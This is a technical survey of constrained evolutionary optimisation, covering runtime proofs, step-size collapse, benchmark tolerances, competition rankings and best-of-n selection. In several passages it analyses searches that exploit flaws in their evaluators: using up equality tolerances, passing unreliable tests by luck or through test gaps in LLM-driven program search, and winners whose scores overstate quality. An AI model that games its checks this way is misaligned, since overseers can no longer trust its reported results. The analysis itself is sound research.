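There are two kinds of item, half of each. Items of type b have mean weight $n^2$ and variance 2. Items of type a are heavier by a tiny amount $\delta$ but have variance 1. The selection must contain at least 51% of the items, so $k = 0.51n$. A selection of exactly $k$ items, $\ell$ of them of type b, has the ceiling

$$f = k(n^2+\delta) - \delta\ell + \sqrt{k+\ell}$$

With 100 items, $k$ is 51 and $\delta$ is about 0.058. The first term is the same for every selection of 51 items, so only the other two matter. Their sum is 7.154 with one item of type b, 7.279 with 24, and 7.172 with 50. The best selection has the lowest sum, and it takes all 50 items of type a and one of type b. Taking one item of type a and 50 of type b is nearly as good, and every mixture in between is worse.

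The (1+1) EA usually ends up in the trap. While its selection is too small, fitness depends only on the number of items, so the mixture stays random and about half the items are of type b. The worst mixture has 48% of type b, so an even split is slightly past it, on the side that leads to the trap. Once the selection is feasible, adding an item increases the value being minimized by at least 10,000, far more than a better mixture can reduce it. Dropping below 51 items would make the selection infeasible, so the algorithm can only swap items, and it accepts the swaps that bring in more of type b.

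When a solution has 50 items of type b, a copy with fewer type b items is no worse only if it has at most two. To produce such a copy, the algorithm would have to make 48 swaps in a single mutation, which has a probability below 1 in $10^{187}$. Neumann and Witt prove that, with a probability that approaches one as $n$ grows, the running time is at least $e^{cn}$ for some positive constant $c$.

They also ran the algorithm 30 times at each of six sizes. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many runs would succeed if success depended only on which side of the hump the random start fell on.

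| Items | Runs that found the optimum first | Expected from the start alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 30 | 10 |
| 200 | 11 of 30 | 8 |
| 500 | 6 of 30 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 30 | 3 |
| 1,500 | 1 of 30 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 of 30 | 1 |

Whether the algorithm finds the optimum seems to depend almost entirely on where it starts. At 100 items, anyone who restarts it a few times will probably find the optimum, despite the exponential bound. At 10,000 items, only about one start in 44,000 would fall on the side that leads to the optimum. Getting trapped also does little harm at 100 items, where the trap's ceiling is only about 0.02 above the best one, in a total of 510,010. An engineer would happily accept that second-best solution, but the theorem is about reaching the exact optimum.

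Neumann and Witt's remedy is a second algorithm, GSEMO, which treats expected weight and variance as separate objectives instead of adding the mean and the standard deviation together. It keeps every selection that no other selection dominates. Swapping an item of type b for one of type a raises the expected weight by $\delta$ and lowers the variance by 1. Neither selection dominates the other, so GSEMO keeps both and can continue swapping. The expected number of steps to reach the optimum is $O(n^3 \log n)$, meaning at most a constant times $n^3 \log n$.

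GSEMO still ranks every infeasible selection below every feasible one. Its advantage comes entirely from keeping feasible candidates that a single score would have discarded. Keeping them can make the population very large if there are many trade-offs, but Neumann and Witt describe a variant that needs at most $n^2$ members.

Using violation as the second objective gives no such guarantee. *Analysis of Solution Quality of a Multiobjective Optimization-based Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) contains a knapsack problem on which an algorithm of that kind gets stuck even though it keeps infeasible candidates. Its population shrinks to two kinds of packing, a locally optimal one and an infeasible one. Only the best packing or one other infeasible packing could change this, and producing either requires flipping a fixed fraction of the bits at once. A population of $N$ makes that event at most about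 $N$ times as likely, which hardly matters when the probability is exponentially small.

### Slow progress at a limit

A constraint can also slow a search down without trapping it. LeadingOnes is a standard test function that counts the ones before the first zero in a string, so 1101 scores 2. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the (1+1) EA on LeadingOnes with Constraints*, added a rule that a string may contain at most $B$ ones. The best string then has $B$ ones followed only by zeros. They proved that the (1+1) EA needs

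$$\Theta\left(n^2 + n(n-B)\log B\right)$$

steps on average, where $\Theta$ means that the time grows in proportion to the expression, up to constant factors. The first term is the time without a limit, and the second is the price of the constraint. If $B$ is close to $n$, or very small, the second term adds nothing to the order of growth. At $B = n/2$ it multiplies the time by a factor of order $\log n$.

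The delay comes from ones that count toward the limit without raising the score. If a 1,000-bit string has a limit of 500 ones and its first 499 bits are already ones, a single stray one among the last 500 positions brings the total to 500. The algorithm then can't add the missing one until it removes the stray, which takes about 2,700 steps on average. After that, a new stray is 500 times as likely to appear as the missing one, because it can appear in any of 500 positions, and the algorithm accepts it because the score is unchanged. By this reckoning, the last leading one takes about 900,000 steps, against about 1,650 without the limit.

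Friedrich and colleagues fixed this by making the algorithm prefer the string with fewer ones in total when two strings have the same number of leading ones. Strays then disappear and do not return, so the last step in the example takes about 5,400 steps, and the average for the whole search falls to order $n^2$ for any $B$ below $n$. They also showed that the original algorithm makes most of its progress in order $n^2$ steps and slows down only in a last stretch whose length is proportional to $n - B$.

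### When infeasible candidates help

Suppose a better feasible string differs from the current one in five particular bits out of 100, and every partial change breaks the constraint. A search that rejects infeasible strings must flip all five at once, which takes about 26 billion steps on average. If the search accepts infeasible strings, and each flip raises the score, it can make the changes one at a time in about 600 steps. But accepting infeasible strings does harm if the rising scores lead to a high peak deep in the infeasible region, because moving back toward feasible strings would then lower the score.

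Yu and Zhou (2008), in *On the usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, derived two general conditions for infeasible candidates to help the search, one sufficient and one necessary. They also showed that using such candidates can make a hard problem easy for an evolutionary algorithm.

*Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) re-examines an earlier argument, based on two test problems, that infeasible candidates can help or hinder depending on the landscape. In their view, the important effect is on the probability of finding the global optimum, not on how the running time grows. Neumann and Witt's runs suggest why that distinction matters. An average running time can be enormous because some runs never finish, even when the others finish quickly.

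### Climbing beside a limit

For problems with real-valued variables, researchers usually study evolution strategies, which mutate a candidate by adding normally distributed noise. The algorithm adjusts the typical size of the noise, called the step size $\sigma$, as it runs.

In *Markov Chain Analysis of Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on a Linear Constrained Problem*, Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2015) studied one of the simplest constrained cases. The score rises at a constant rate in one direction, and a single straight limit cuts across the search space. The angle $\theta$ is between the direction of steepest ascent and the direction that points straight at the limit, so the search climbs almost directly into the limit when $\theta$ is near zero and parallel to it when $\theta$ is 90 degrees.

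At any angle above zero, the search can always improve by moving along the limit, so there is no optimum. A successful search continues forever, taking larger and larger steps. The set-up represents a search that, relative to its step size, is close to a limit but far from its optimum.

In each round, the parent produces $\lambda$ feasible children. The algorithm redraws any infeasible child until it gets a feasible one, which is a form of the death penalty. The best child then replaces the parent, even if it scores lower.

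#### Why good steps become rare

The probability that a random draw is feasible depends on the distance to the limit divided by the step size, which Chotard and colleagues call $\delta$ (unrelated to the weight difference above). This probability is $\Phi(\delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 98% at two step sizes from the limit, 84% at one and 50% on the limit, so feasible draws never become rare.

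Improvements become rarer near the limit as the angle $\theta$ shrinks. The limit excludes the draws that go furthest towards it, and when $\theta$ is small, those are mostly the draws with the highest scores. For a parent on the limit, the points that are both feasible and better form a wedge with an opening of $\theta$ degrees, so a random draw lands in it with probability $\theta/360$. Far from the limit, half of all draws are improvements.

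| Angle | Draws that are feasible and better | Best of 5 feasible children beats the parent | Best of 20 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.4% | 13% | 43% |
| 10° | 2.8% | 25% | 68% |
| 30° | 8.3% | 60% | 97% |
| 60° | 16.7% | 87% | over 99% |

Even so, Chotard and colleagues proved that if the step size stays constant, the score keeps rising forever at a constant average speed. At small angles $\theta$ (in radians), the gain per child is roughly $\theta^2$ step sizes, so halving the angle makes the search four times slower.

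#### Why the step size collapses

Problems begin when the algorithm adjusts its own step size, $\sigma$. Under cumulative step-size adaptation, it keeps a sum of the recent winning steps, called the path, that gives older steps less weight. If the path is longer than random selection would produce, the winners have been moving in a consistent direction, so the algorithm increases $\sigma$. If the path is shorter, it decreases $\sigma$.

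In the version that Chotard and colleagues could analyse fully, the path contains only the latest step. They proved that the logarithm of the step size then changes at the average rate

$$r = \frac{1}{2dn}\left(E\|G\|^2 - 2\right)$$

per round. Here $G$ is the winning step in units of $\sigma$, restricted to the plane that contains the direction of ascent and the direction towards the limit. The number of dimensions is $n$, and $d$ is a damping constant. Random selection would give an average squared length of 2, or 1 for each of the two directions.

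With five children far from the limit, the winner's squared step averages 1.80 in the direction of ascent and 1 sideways. The total, 2.80, is above 2, so the step size grows. When the parent is on the limit and the angle approaches zero, the winner is the child that retreats least from the limit, and its squared step in that direction averages about 0.08. Adding the sideways 1 gives a total of 1.08, well below 2, so the step size shrinks.

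In two dimensions with $d = 1$, a value of 1.08 in every round would cut the step size by about a fifth each time. After 50 rounds, the step size would be a hundred-thousandth of its original size. All the step sizes would add up to only about five times the first, so the search would stop at a point with no special properties.

A real run fluctuates more than this, because a smaller step size puts the limit further away relative to the step. Chotard and colleagues proved that $\delta$ nevertheless settles into a stable distribution, so $r$ has a definite value. They had to use simulation to find whether $r$ is positive or negative in a given case.

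#### Which searches stall

In the simulations, the smallest population that avoids a stall grows in proportion to $1/\theta$ as the angle shrinks. The algorithm can instead avoid a stall by remembering more steps. Its memory covers about $1/c$ rounds, where $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and the largest $c$ that works is proportional to $\theta^2$. Halving a small angle therefore requires about twice the population or about four times the memory. No fixed combination of population size and memory length appears to be enough for every angle.

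A rough argument gives the same proportions. The children closest to the limit differ in their distance from it by about $1/\lambda$ step sizes. Moving one step size sideways helps a child only as much as moving about $\theta$ step sizes towards the limit, so it rarely decides which child wins, and the average sideways drift is about $\lambda\theta$. This drift has to make up for the missing movement towards the limit, so $\lambda\theta$ must exceed some constant. A longer memory helps because random sideways steps cancel out over time while the drift accumulates.

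Dirk Arnold had reached similar conclusions in a series of papers from 2008 onwards, using simplified models that assumed that the stable distribution exists. Chotard and colleagues proved that it does, and they report that their results largely agree with Arnold's. When the memory is longer than one step, though, they too rely on simulation.

They also cite Arnold's finding that the algorithm can avoid the stall by repairing infeasible children, moving each to the nearest point on the limit. The same population size and memory setting then work at every angle. The repaired children are all exactly on the limit, so only their sideways movement distinguishes them, however small its benefit. Another option is to let the algorithm adapt the shape of its mutations as well as their size. Stretching the mutations along the limit has the same effect as increasing the angle.

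### A steady state near the boundary

Spettel and Beyer (2018), in *Analysis of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-σ-Self-Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Repair by Projection*, studied a cone-shaped feasible region with the optimum at its tip. Their strategy repairs infeasible children by moving them to the nearest point of the cone, then averages the best $\mu$ children to obtain the next parent. Each child inherits a slightly altered step size, so selection also acts on step sizes.

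The search settles into a steady state near the boundary. When $\mu = 1$, the parent moves along the boundary. When several children are averaged to form the parent, it lies inside the boundary, because the average of several points on a rounded surface lies beneath it. In 1,000 dimensions, with the cone parameter $\xi$ at 20, ten children per round and the most effective step size, the parent is about 3% inside for $\mu = 2$ and 6% inside for $\mu = 3$, according to Spettel and Beyer's formula. Members of a population can therefore be at a limit while their average stays some distance inside it.

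For any cone width, the search here approaches the tip without stalling, as fast as the same strategy would approach the bottom of a round, unconstrained bowl. Repair seems essential to this. With the settings above and a single parent on the boundary, only about one draw in 4,000 is feasible, because a random step in so many dimensions nearly always leads away from the cone's axis. Redrawing instead of repairing would therefore take thousands of attempts for each child.

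These results are approximations rather than strict proofs, because Spettel and Beyer ignore random fluctuations and assume a very large number of dimensions. Their formulas match simulated runs well in the steady state, but predict that the search reaches that state sooner than it does. *Analysis of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-CSA-ES with Repair by Projection* (Spettel and Beyer, 2019) applies the same method to cumulative step-size adaptation, and its predictions also agree with real runs.

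### Passing the check by luck

The discussion so far assumes that the check always gives the same result for the same candidate. If the check is noisy, a slightly infeasible candidate sometimes passes. An elitist algorithm, which keeps the best candidate it has found, may then keep that candidate indefinitely.

Friedrich and colleagues tested LeadingOnes with a noisy limit. Each 1-bit in the string has a random weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a string passes if its total weight is at most $B$. With $B = 75$, a string with 76 1-bits passes about 13% of checks, and a string with 77 passes about 1%.

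Suppose a (1+1) EA checks each string once and stores the verdict. Starting from 75 leading ones, it would need about 2,200 steps to produce a string with 76 that passes by chance, and about 24,000 more to reach 77. Each string that passed by chance would from then on beat every string that passes reliably. The final candidate would fail 99% of fresh checks.

The algorithm that Friedrich and colleagues ran draws new weights for both the parent and the child in every step instead of storing verdicts, which causes the opposite problem. A string with exactly $B$ ones fails half its checks, so the (1+1) EA repeatedly reaches the limit, replaces a good parent with a worse child, and has to climb back.

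A version with ten parents did much better in their experiments because it deletes only the worst string in each step, so one unlucky check can't destroy all its progress. After an initial phase, all but the worst of its strings had $B - 2$ leading ones. With $B = 75$ that is 73, and a string with 73 ones fails only about 1% of checks. Nobody had specified this safety margin; it came from checking the surviving strings repeatedly.

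If the designer knows the distribution of the noise, they can calculate the margin instead, using the formula that Neumann and Witt use. For a 99% chance of passing, the mean weight plus 2.33 standard deviations must not exceed 75. The largest number of ones that satisfies this is also 73.

### If a language model writes the changes

The proofs assume blind mutation, in which bits flip independently and random steps favour no direction. A language model that rewrites a program can change dozens of related lines at once, and its edits may take account of what the constraint requires. A swap that blind mutation makes once in 27,000 steps is an ordinary edit for such a model. On Neumann and Witt's trap, a program that picked the items with the smallest variance would find the optimum immediately. Their exponential bound therefore does not estimate how long a search like AlphaEvolve would take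 on a comparable problem.

The encouraging results don't automatically carry over to search in which a language model proposes the changes, either. GSEMO's time bound requires every swap to have some minimum chance of occurring. Blind mutation guarantees this, but a language model may never propose a particular change, however long the search runs.

The step size collapses only if a rule makes changes smaller when recent ones have not improved the result. Program search has no $\sigma$, but a system that responded to rejected programs by asking for more cautious edits might behave similarly, though this is only an analogy. The preference for slack depends less on how mutation works. Among programs with equal scores, preferring those that leave some of their time limit unused would make room for later additions, although a language model might remove wasted running time without such a rule.

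The argument about lucky survivors transfers most directly, because it depends only on the number of attempts and on verdicts being stored. If a faulty program passes an unreliable test 1% of the time, a search that generates 300 such programs has a 95% chance of accepting at least one. Rerunning the test on accepted programs exposes most of those that passed by luck, but not those that exploit a gap in the test, since they pass every time.

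## Benchmark experiments on constrained evolutionary search

Unlike the proofs, benchmark experiments can compare the full-sized algorithms people use. The most informative experiments change only the ranking rule, so any consistent difference in results must come from the ranking.

### Changing only the ranking

In the paper that introduced stochastic ranking, Runarsson and Yao used 13 numerical benchmark problems, labelled g01 to g13, with between 2 and 20 variables each. Liang, Runarsson and colleagues later extended the set to 24 problems in *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (2006) and estimated how much of each search space is feasible. For eight of the original 13, the share is about 0.01% or less, so 200 random candidates would usually include no feasible one.

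The search algorithm was a (30,200) evolution strategy, in which 30 parents produce 200 children each generation and the 30 best-ranked children become the next parents. Keeping 15% of the children gives a selection intensity of about 1.55 under any ranking rule. Runarsson and Yao ran the algorithm 30 times on each problem. Each run lasted up to 1,750 generations (350,000 candidates), or up to 175 generations for g12.

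$P_f$ is the probability of comparing by score when a candidate is infeasible. With $P_f$ set to 0.45, all 30 runs found the optimum on problems g01, g03, g04, g08, g11 and g12, and 20 of the 30 found it on g06.

Runarsson and Yao then tested Joines and Houck's dynamic penalty in the same evolution strategy. When the penalty coefficient was half the generation number, stochastic ranking did better on ten of the 13 problems by all four reported measures (best, median, mean and worst result). The two methods tied on g12. On g02 the penalty found the best single solution but did worse on the other three measures. On g09 stochastic ranking found the best single solution, but the penalty did better on the other three. Squaring the schedule improved the penalty's results on most problems, but it then beat stochastic ranking only on g02.

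With the slower schedule, the dynamic penalty found no feasible solution to g03, and the formulas suggest why. The task is to maximise a product of ten variables whose squares must add up to 1. The best feasible score is 1. Setting every variable to its maximum of 1 scores 100,000, but the squares then add up to 10, a violation of 9. By the last generation the penalty coefficient has reached 875, so the penalty is 875 times 81, or about 70,900. The penalised score is therefore about 29,100, still far above any feasible score. Under the squared schedule, which did find feasible solutions, the feasible optimum overtakes this corner at about generation 70, and the corner stops being even a local peak by about generation 106.

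#### Feasible candidates always first

Setting $P_f$ to zero ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, as Deb's feasibility rules do. This gave worse results than $P_f = 0.45$ on g03, g04, g05, g11, g12 and g13, and about the same results on the other seven.

Five of the six problems have thin or disconnected feasible regions. Four of them (g03, g05, g11 and g13) are the only problems in the set with equality constraints, which confine feasible candidates to a thin sheet or curve. In g12, the feasible region consists of 729 separate small balls. A search that always prefers feasible candidates has difficulty moving along a thin sheet or crossing from one ball to the next, because nearly every intermediate step is infeasible. Runarsson and Yao describe infeasible regions as "bridges" for this reason. In the sixth problem, g04, about half the search space is feasible, and nothing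 obvious explains the worse result.

For the other seven problems, the simplest rule worsened results slightly or not at all. Some of these problems may even require a strict rule. On g06, all runs found the optimum when Runarsson and Yao lowered $P_f$ to 0.425.

#### A small change with a large effect

Raising $P_f$ from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the results on most problems, especially g04 and g13. But only 6 of the 30 runs on g10 found a feasible solution, while all runs on the other 12 problems found one.

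A small increase in the chance of winning each comparison has a larger effect over many comparisons. An infeasible candidate that beats its feasible rivals only on score wins the majority of 201 comparisons about 8% of the time when that chance is 0.45, and about 24% of the time when it is 0.475.

Infeasible candidates also have an unusually large advantage on g10, which asks for the smallest sum of three variables. The best feasible sum is about 7,049, but without the constraints it could fall to 2,100, the total of the variables' lower bounds. Only about one random candidate in 100,000 is feasible. If selection favours the score too heavily on such a problem, the population can drift far from the feasible region, with few feasible candidates to draw it back.

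Runarsson and Yao found that when $P_f$ exceeds one half, feasible solutions become very hard to find on every problem except g12, where the constraint does not exclude the best score. They recommend values between 0.4 and 0.5. The best setting is therefore close to the point where the search fails, and for g10 a value of 0.475 is already too high.

The ranking rule was only partly responsible for these results. When Runarsson and Yao repeated g10 with a slower adjustment of the mutation step sizes, the results improved significantly. Their method also did better on nearly every problem than an algorithm by Koziel and Michalewicz that had used four times as many evaluations. That comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of ranking, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

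### Why the best answers lie at the limit

On ten of the 13 problems, at least one constraint is active (exactly at its limit) at the known optimum, and on g02 one is very nearly active. Only g08 and g12 have their best solution inside the feasible region.

Four of these eleven problems are counted only because they have equality constraints, which every feasible candidate must meet exactly, so they are weak evidence that selection pushes candidates toward limits. In seven of the nine problems with only inequality constraints, where a candidate could leave slack, the best solution is still at or next to a limit.

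In g12, one of the two exceptions, the score peaks at the centre of one of the feasible balls, so the constraint has no effect on the best answer. In the other, g08, the best feasible score is about 0.096, at a peak inside the feasible region, but the same formula gives scores of more than 1,500 in a part of the search space that the constraints exclude, and a search that ignored the constraints would go there. Constraints can therefore be necessary even when the best feasible answer does not lie on any of their boundaries.

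Liang and colleagues list at least one active constraint for 21 of their 24 problems. Listing g19 as one of the three exceptions appears to be a mistake, because all five of its constraints are active, to within rounding, at their own best-known solution. The corrected count would be 22, although this includes g20, for which they had only a slightly infeasible solution.

However, test designers choose where the optimum lies, so such counts do not give a rate for problems in general. Hellwig and Beyer (2018), in *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization*, review another test suite, COCO, whose constrained problems are built with the optimum on the boundary of the feasible region. They suggest adding an option to move the optimum inside the region, which could make some problems harder. They think the current design may favour algorithms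 that work mostly outside the region and approach the boundary from there.

On all these problems, the constraint has no purpose beyond its formula, and a search that stopped short of the limit on g10 would return a worse answer. Using up the slack is a fault only when the formula imperfectly captures what the designer wanted or the limit leaves out a safety margin.

### When the search uses up the tolerance

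In Runarsson and Yao's experiment, the best run on g05, a minimization problem, scored 5126.497, slightly below the true optimum of 5126.498. This was possible because the evaluator accepted small deviations from the problem's three equality constraints. Runarsson and Yao noticed the discrepancy and explained it the same way.

For the 2006 competition, Liang and colleagues allowed equality constraints to be violated by up to 0.0001, and the benchmark's published best-known values make use of this allowance. In problem g11, for example, the goal is to minimize $x_1^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2$ subject to $x_2 = x_1^2$. If the equation holds exactly, the minimum is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, at $x_2 = 0.5$. If $x_1^2$ may fall short of $x_2$ by 0.0001, the minimum drops to 0.7499. This is the published value, and the published solution has $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_1^2 = 0.4999$.

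In g03, the squares of the variables may add up to 1.0001 instead of 1. The score grows with the fifth power of this sum, so the best value rises from 1 to $1.0001^5$, or 1.0005001, which again matches the published figure.

Hellwig and Beyer report that the competition counted a run as successful if it found a feasible solution within 0.0001 of the best-known value. The last column below shows whether the best solution that satisfies the equations exactly would pass that test.

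| Problem | Goal | Best value if equations hold exactly | Published best value with the allowance | Would the exact solution count as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g03 | Highest | 1 | 1.0005001 | No |
| g05 | Lowest | 5126.498 | 5126.4967 | No |
| g11 | Lowest | 0.75 | 0.7499 | Just |
| g13 | Lowest | 0.0539498 | 0.0539415 | Yes |

On g03 and g05, an algorithm that found the best solution satisfying the equations exactly would fail the test. To succeed, it has to use most of the tolerance allowed on those equations. Tuning algorithms for this success rate therefore also selects for those that exploit the tolerance.

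The gains are trivial and predictable. The score improves by one unit per unit of allowance on g11 and by about five on g03, so an allowance ten times smaller would reduce the gain to about a tenth.

Satisfying a constraint within a tolerance is also different from plainly violating it. Runarsson and Yao mention an earlier solution to g04, by Homaifar and colleagues, that broke two constraints but had a score similar to the optimum, so a reader could not have told it from a correct answer by the score alone.

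### When the constraints move

In practice, limits often change while a system is in use. A power company, for example, has to reschedule its plants as demand and capacity shift. A population that has gathered at the old limit may then no longer be near the best solution, while candidates that looked useless before may be close to it.

In *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018) tested four ranking rules under such changes: a fixed penalty, the feasibility rules, the epsilon-constrained method and stochastic ranking. All four used the same search algorithm, differential evolution, which creates a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two members of the population to a third. If the members become near-copies of each other, these differences shrink towards zero and new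 candidates barely differ from existing ones. Loss of diversity should therefore be particularly harmful to this algorithm.

One experiment compared feasibility rules, the epsilon-constrained method, stochastic ranking and a penalty on 14 changing test problems, running each problem 30 times. No method was best overall. The feasibility rules and the epsilon-constrained method had the lowest average error over the run. Stochastic ranking needed the fewest evaluations to reach a good solution when it succeeded. The penalty succeeded most often, but its average error was sometimes several times that of the others. On one problem, the average errors were 0.30 for the feasibility rules, 0.36 for the epsilon-constrained method, 0.46 for stochastic ranking and 1.51 for the penalty.

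The choice of measure explains part of this. The usual error measure ignores constraint violations and had favoured the more lenient rules, so whenever the best candidate in a generation was infeasible, Ameca-Alducin and colleagues replaced its error with that of the worst candidate in the population. This correction is sensible, but it penalises the lenient rules for every generation in which an infeasible candidate ranks first, even if that candidate later produces a good feasible one. The corrected measure would suit a power company that must have a valid schedule at every moment, but not a designer who only needs a good answer at the end.

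The test problems also have little variety, since all of them derive from g24, a two-variable problem in which about 80% of the search space is feasible. *On the Behaviour of Differential Evolution for Problems with Dynamic Linear Constraints* (Hasani-Shoreh, Ameca-Alducin and colleagues, 2019) criticised this benchmark for its small size and large feasible regions, and introduced a replacement with 30 variables and a linear constraint that shifts or rotates 100 times during a run. Between changes, the algorithm has 500, 1,000 or 2,000 evaluations, which amounts to 25 to 100 generations with its population of 20.

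Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues compared an adaptive penalty, the feasibility rules and the epsilon-constrained method on four objective functions, and found that both the size and the frequency of the changes affected performance. Their algorithm restarts its population whenever it detects a change, which removes outdated candidates but also any variety that a ranking rule had preserved. The experiment can therefore show how quickly each rule recovers from a fresh start, but it cannot show whether keeping infeasible candidates prepares a population for a change.

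### Diversity is rarely measured

Ameca-Alducin and colleagues expected the epsilon-constrained method and stochastic ranking to maintain more diversity than the feasibility rules, and expected the extra diversity to help after a change. Their average errors give little support for this, since the feasibility rules did about as well as the epsilon-constrained method and often better than stochastic ranking. But the experiment does not refute it, because none of their six measures records how much the candidates in a population differ. The two more lenient methods may have failed to preserve diversity, or they may have preserved it without much benefit.

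The standard benchmarks also do not measure how much candidates vary within a population. The Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC), the conference behind the 2006 problem set, held further competitions with new sets in 2010 and 2017. The indicators these competitions required, as listed by Hellwig and Beyer, include the best, median, mean and worst scores, the share of runs that found a feasible solution, and the size of the remaining violations. They also include a standard deviation, which measures the spread of final scores across runs. It could therefore be high even if each of 25 runs ended with a population of identical candidates.

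Runarsson and Yao came somewhat closer by recording the percentage of feasible candidates in the final population at different values of $P_f$. That percentage shows whether feasible and infeasible candidates coexist, but not whether they have different ancestors or come from different parts of the search space. A population of near-copies would count as 100% feasible if they all satisfied the constraints.

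The claim that strict rules reduce diversity rests mainly on theory, on occasional observations such as Deb's, and on scores consistent with it. For example, getting stuck in one of g12's 729 feasible balls would explain the worse scores that Runarsson and Yao saw with strict search, but they did not report how many balls the population occupied over time. Recording the average distance between candidates, or the number of original ancestors with surviving descendants, would test the claim directly and take very little computation.

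### New methods and old test problems

Later researchers have often tested new methods against established ones. In *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang (2007) reported results on 13 benchmark functions that were competitive with stochastic ranking or better. Lagaros and colleagues (2023) introduced eight variants of the feasibility rules and the epsilon-constrained method, based on both how many constraints a candidate breaks and by how much. They reported that these variants outperformed four well-known rules on 14 mathematical and 6 engineering problems.

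All of these tests used the pity beetle algorithm, which Kallioras and colleagues introduced in 2018. Using the same search algorithm throughout makes the comparison between rules fair, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold with a different one. Runarsson and Yao's repeat of g10 gives reason for caution, because changing only the step sizes made a large difference. Inventors of a method also often put more effort into tuning it than into tuning its rivals.

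Broader comparisons tend not to identify a single best method. Lagaros and colleagues report that in a 2003 test of five penalty methods on 33 problems, Miettinen and colleagues found an adaptive penalty the most efficient and a parameter-free one the most reliable. As in the experiments with moving constraints, the best method depended on what the researchers wanted from the search.

### How the competitions rank algorithms

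Hellwig and Beyer criticize how the CEC competitions combine results on many problems into a single ranking. The 2006 technical report does not explain any ranking procedure, and they could not work one out from the published results.

In 2010, the organisers ranked the algorithms on each problem and averaged the ranks. Algorithms that found a feasible solution in all 25 runs came first, ordered by mean score. Those that succeeded in only some runs came next, ordered by success rate. An algorithm with 25 mediocre feasible results would therefore beat one with 24 excellent results and one failure. This ranking extends the feasibility rules to whole algorithms, and it could favour algorithms that use a strict feasibility rule themselves.

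The 2017 competition ranked algorithms by the sum of two ranks, one based on the mean and one based on the median run. Hellwig and Beyer point out that the two can cancel out. If three algorithms finish in one order by mean and in the reverse order by median, all three tie. They say this happens regularly with similar algorithms.

Another weakness of adding up ranks is that the order of two algorithms can depend on a third. Suppose X beats Y on three problems and Y beats X on two. X wins with the lower rank total, 7 to Y's 8. If a third algorithm, Z, then comes last on the three problems where X leads and between Y and X on the other two, X's total rises to 9 while Y's stays at 8. Y now wins, although no result of X or Y has changed.

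Hellwig and Beyer also object that the competition rankings ignore speed and combine results from small and large versions of the same problem, which can hide how an algorithm's performance changes with problem size. The problem sets are not grouped by type, so the overall ranking is little help to a user with a particular kind of constraint. Because the formulas are public, developers can tune an algorithm to individual problems, which the rules forbid, or exploit the formulas directly. COCO reduces this risk by generating random variants of each problem.

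Other objections concern the benchmark problems. The CEC competitions and COCO both let algorithms evaluate infeasible candidates freely. In many real applications, a simulation cannot produce a meaningful result for an infeasible input, so an algorithm could not use infeasible candidates to move between separate feasible regions, which helped on g12. The average number of constraints per problem in the CEC sets fell from seven in 2006 to about two in the later competitions, which Hellwig and Beyer consider low compared with real problems.

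Little of this affects Runarsson and Yao's main comparison. They reported each problem separately and kept the search algorithm the same, so the outcome could not depend on a third competitor or a sum of ranks. The g10 result is a simple count of six feasible runs out of 30, and the gap between that and complete success on the other problems is much too large to be luck.

The recommended range for $P_f$ is less well supported. It comes from the same 13 problems as the reported results, with no held-out test on problems that played no part in choosing the setting. The results on g06 and g10 show that different problems need different values. Even if stochastic ranking placed first in an overall ranking, a user with a problem like g10 would not learn from it that changing one setting by 0.025 could leave most runs without a usable answer.

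## Theory and experiments on best-of-n selection

Runarsson and Yao's algorithm kept the best 15% of its candidates in each of up to 1,750 generations. Best-of-$n$ selects only once, but it keeps a much smaller share of the candidates, 1% if a model produces 100 outputs and 0.1% if it produces 1,000. Because there is only one round to analyse, theory can describe the winner in some detail. Experiments on AI systems can also compare the winner's score with an independent measure of its quality, which the numerical benchmarks don't have.

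### How far one round can go

The winning score grows slowly with $n$. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that an output scores more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. The best of $n$ outputs should therefore score about $z = \sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, the point where $n e^{-z^2/2} = 1$. Logarithms here are natural. The approximation describes the growth well for large $n$ but is too high at practical values of $n$.

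| $n$ | Average winning score, in standard deviations above the mean | $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ | Divergence bound, $\log n - (n-1)/n$ | Chance of outscoring a fresh output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The last two columns do not depend on the scores being normally distributed. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the model would produce without selection. An output that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of all outputs becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely, because the other $n-1$ outputs must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

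Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with an evaluator that scores 1 higher. For $n = 10$ the formula gives 1.40, but the true divergence is 0.69 and never exceeds $\log 2$ for any $n$. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice.

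A small divergence suggests that the model keeps most of its abilities, but it does not show whether the selected outputs obey a constraint. The upper limit on the factor $n u^{n-1}$ is more useful for that. The factor is never more than $n$, so best-of-100 can make a rare kind of output at most 100 times as common.

### Why the winner's score overstates its quality

A high score can come from high quality or from an error in the output's favour, and the highest-scoring output usually has some of both. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 outputs scores on average 3.55 points above the mean, of which 1.77 points are quality and 1.77 are error. With 1,000 outputs, each part rises to 2.29. In both cases, quality improves by only half as much as the score.

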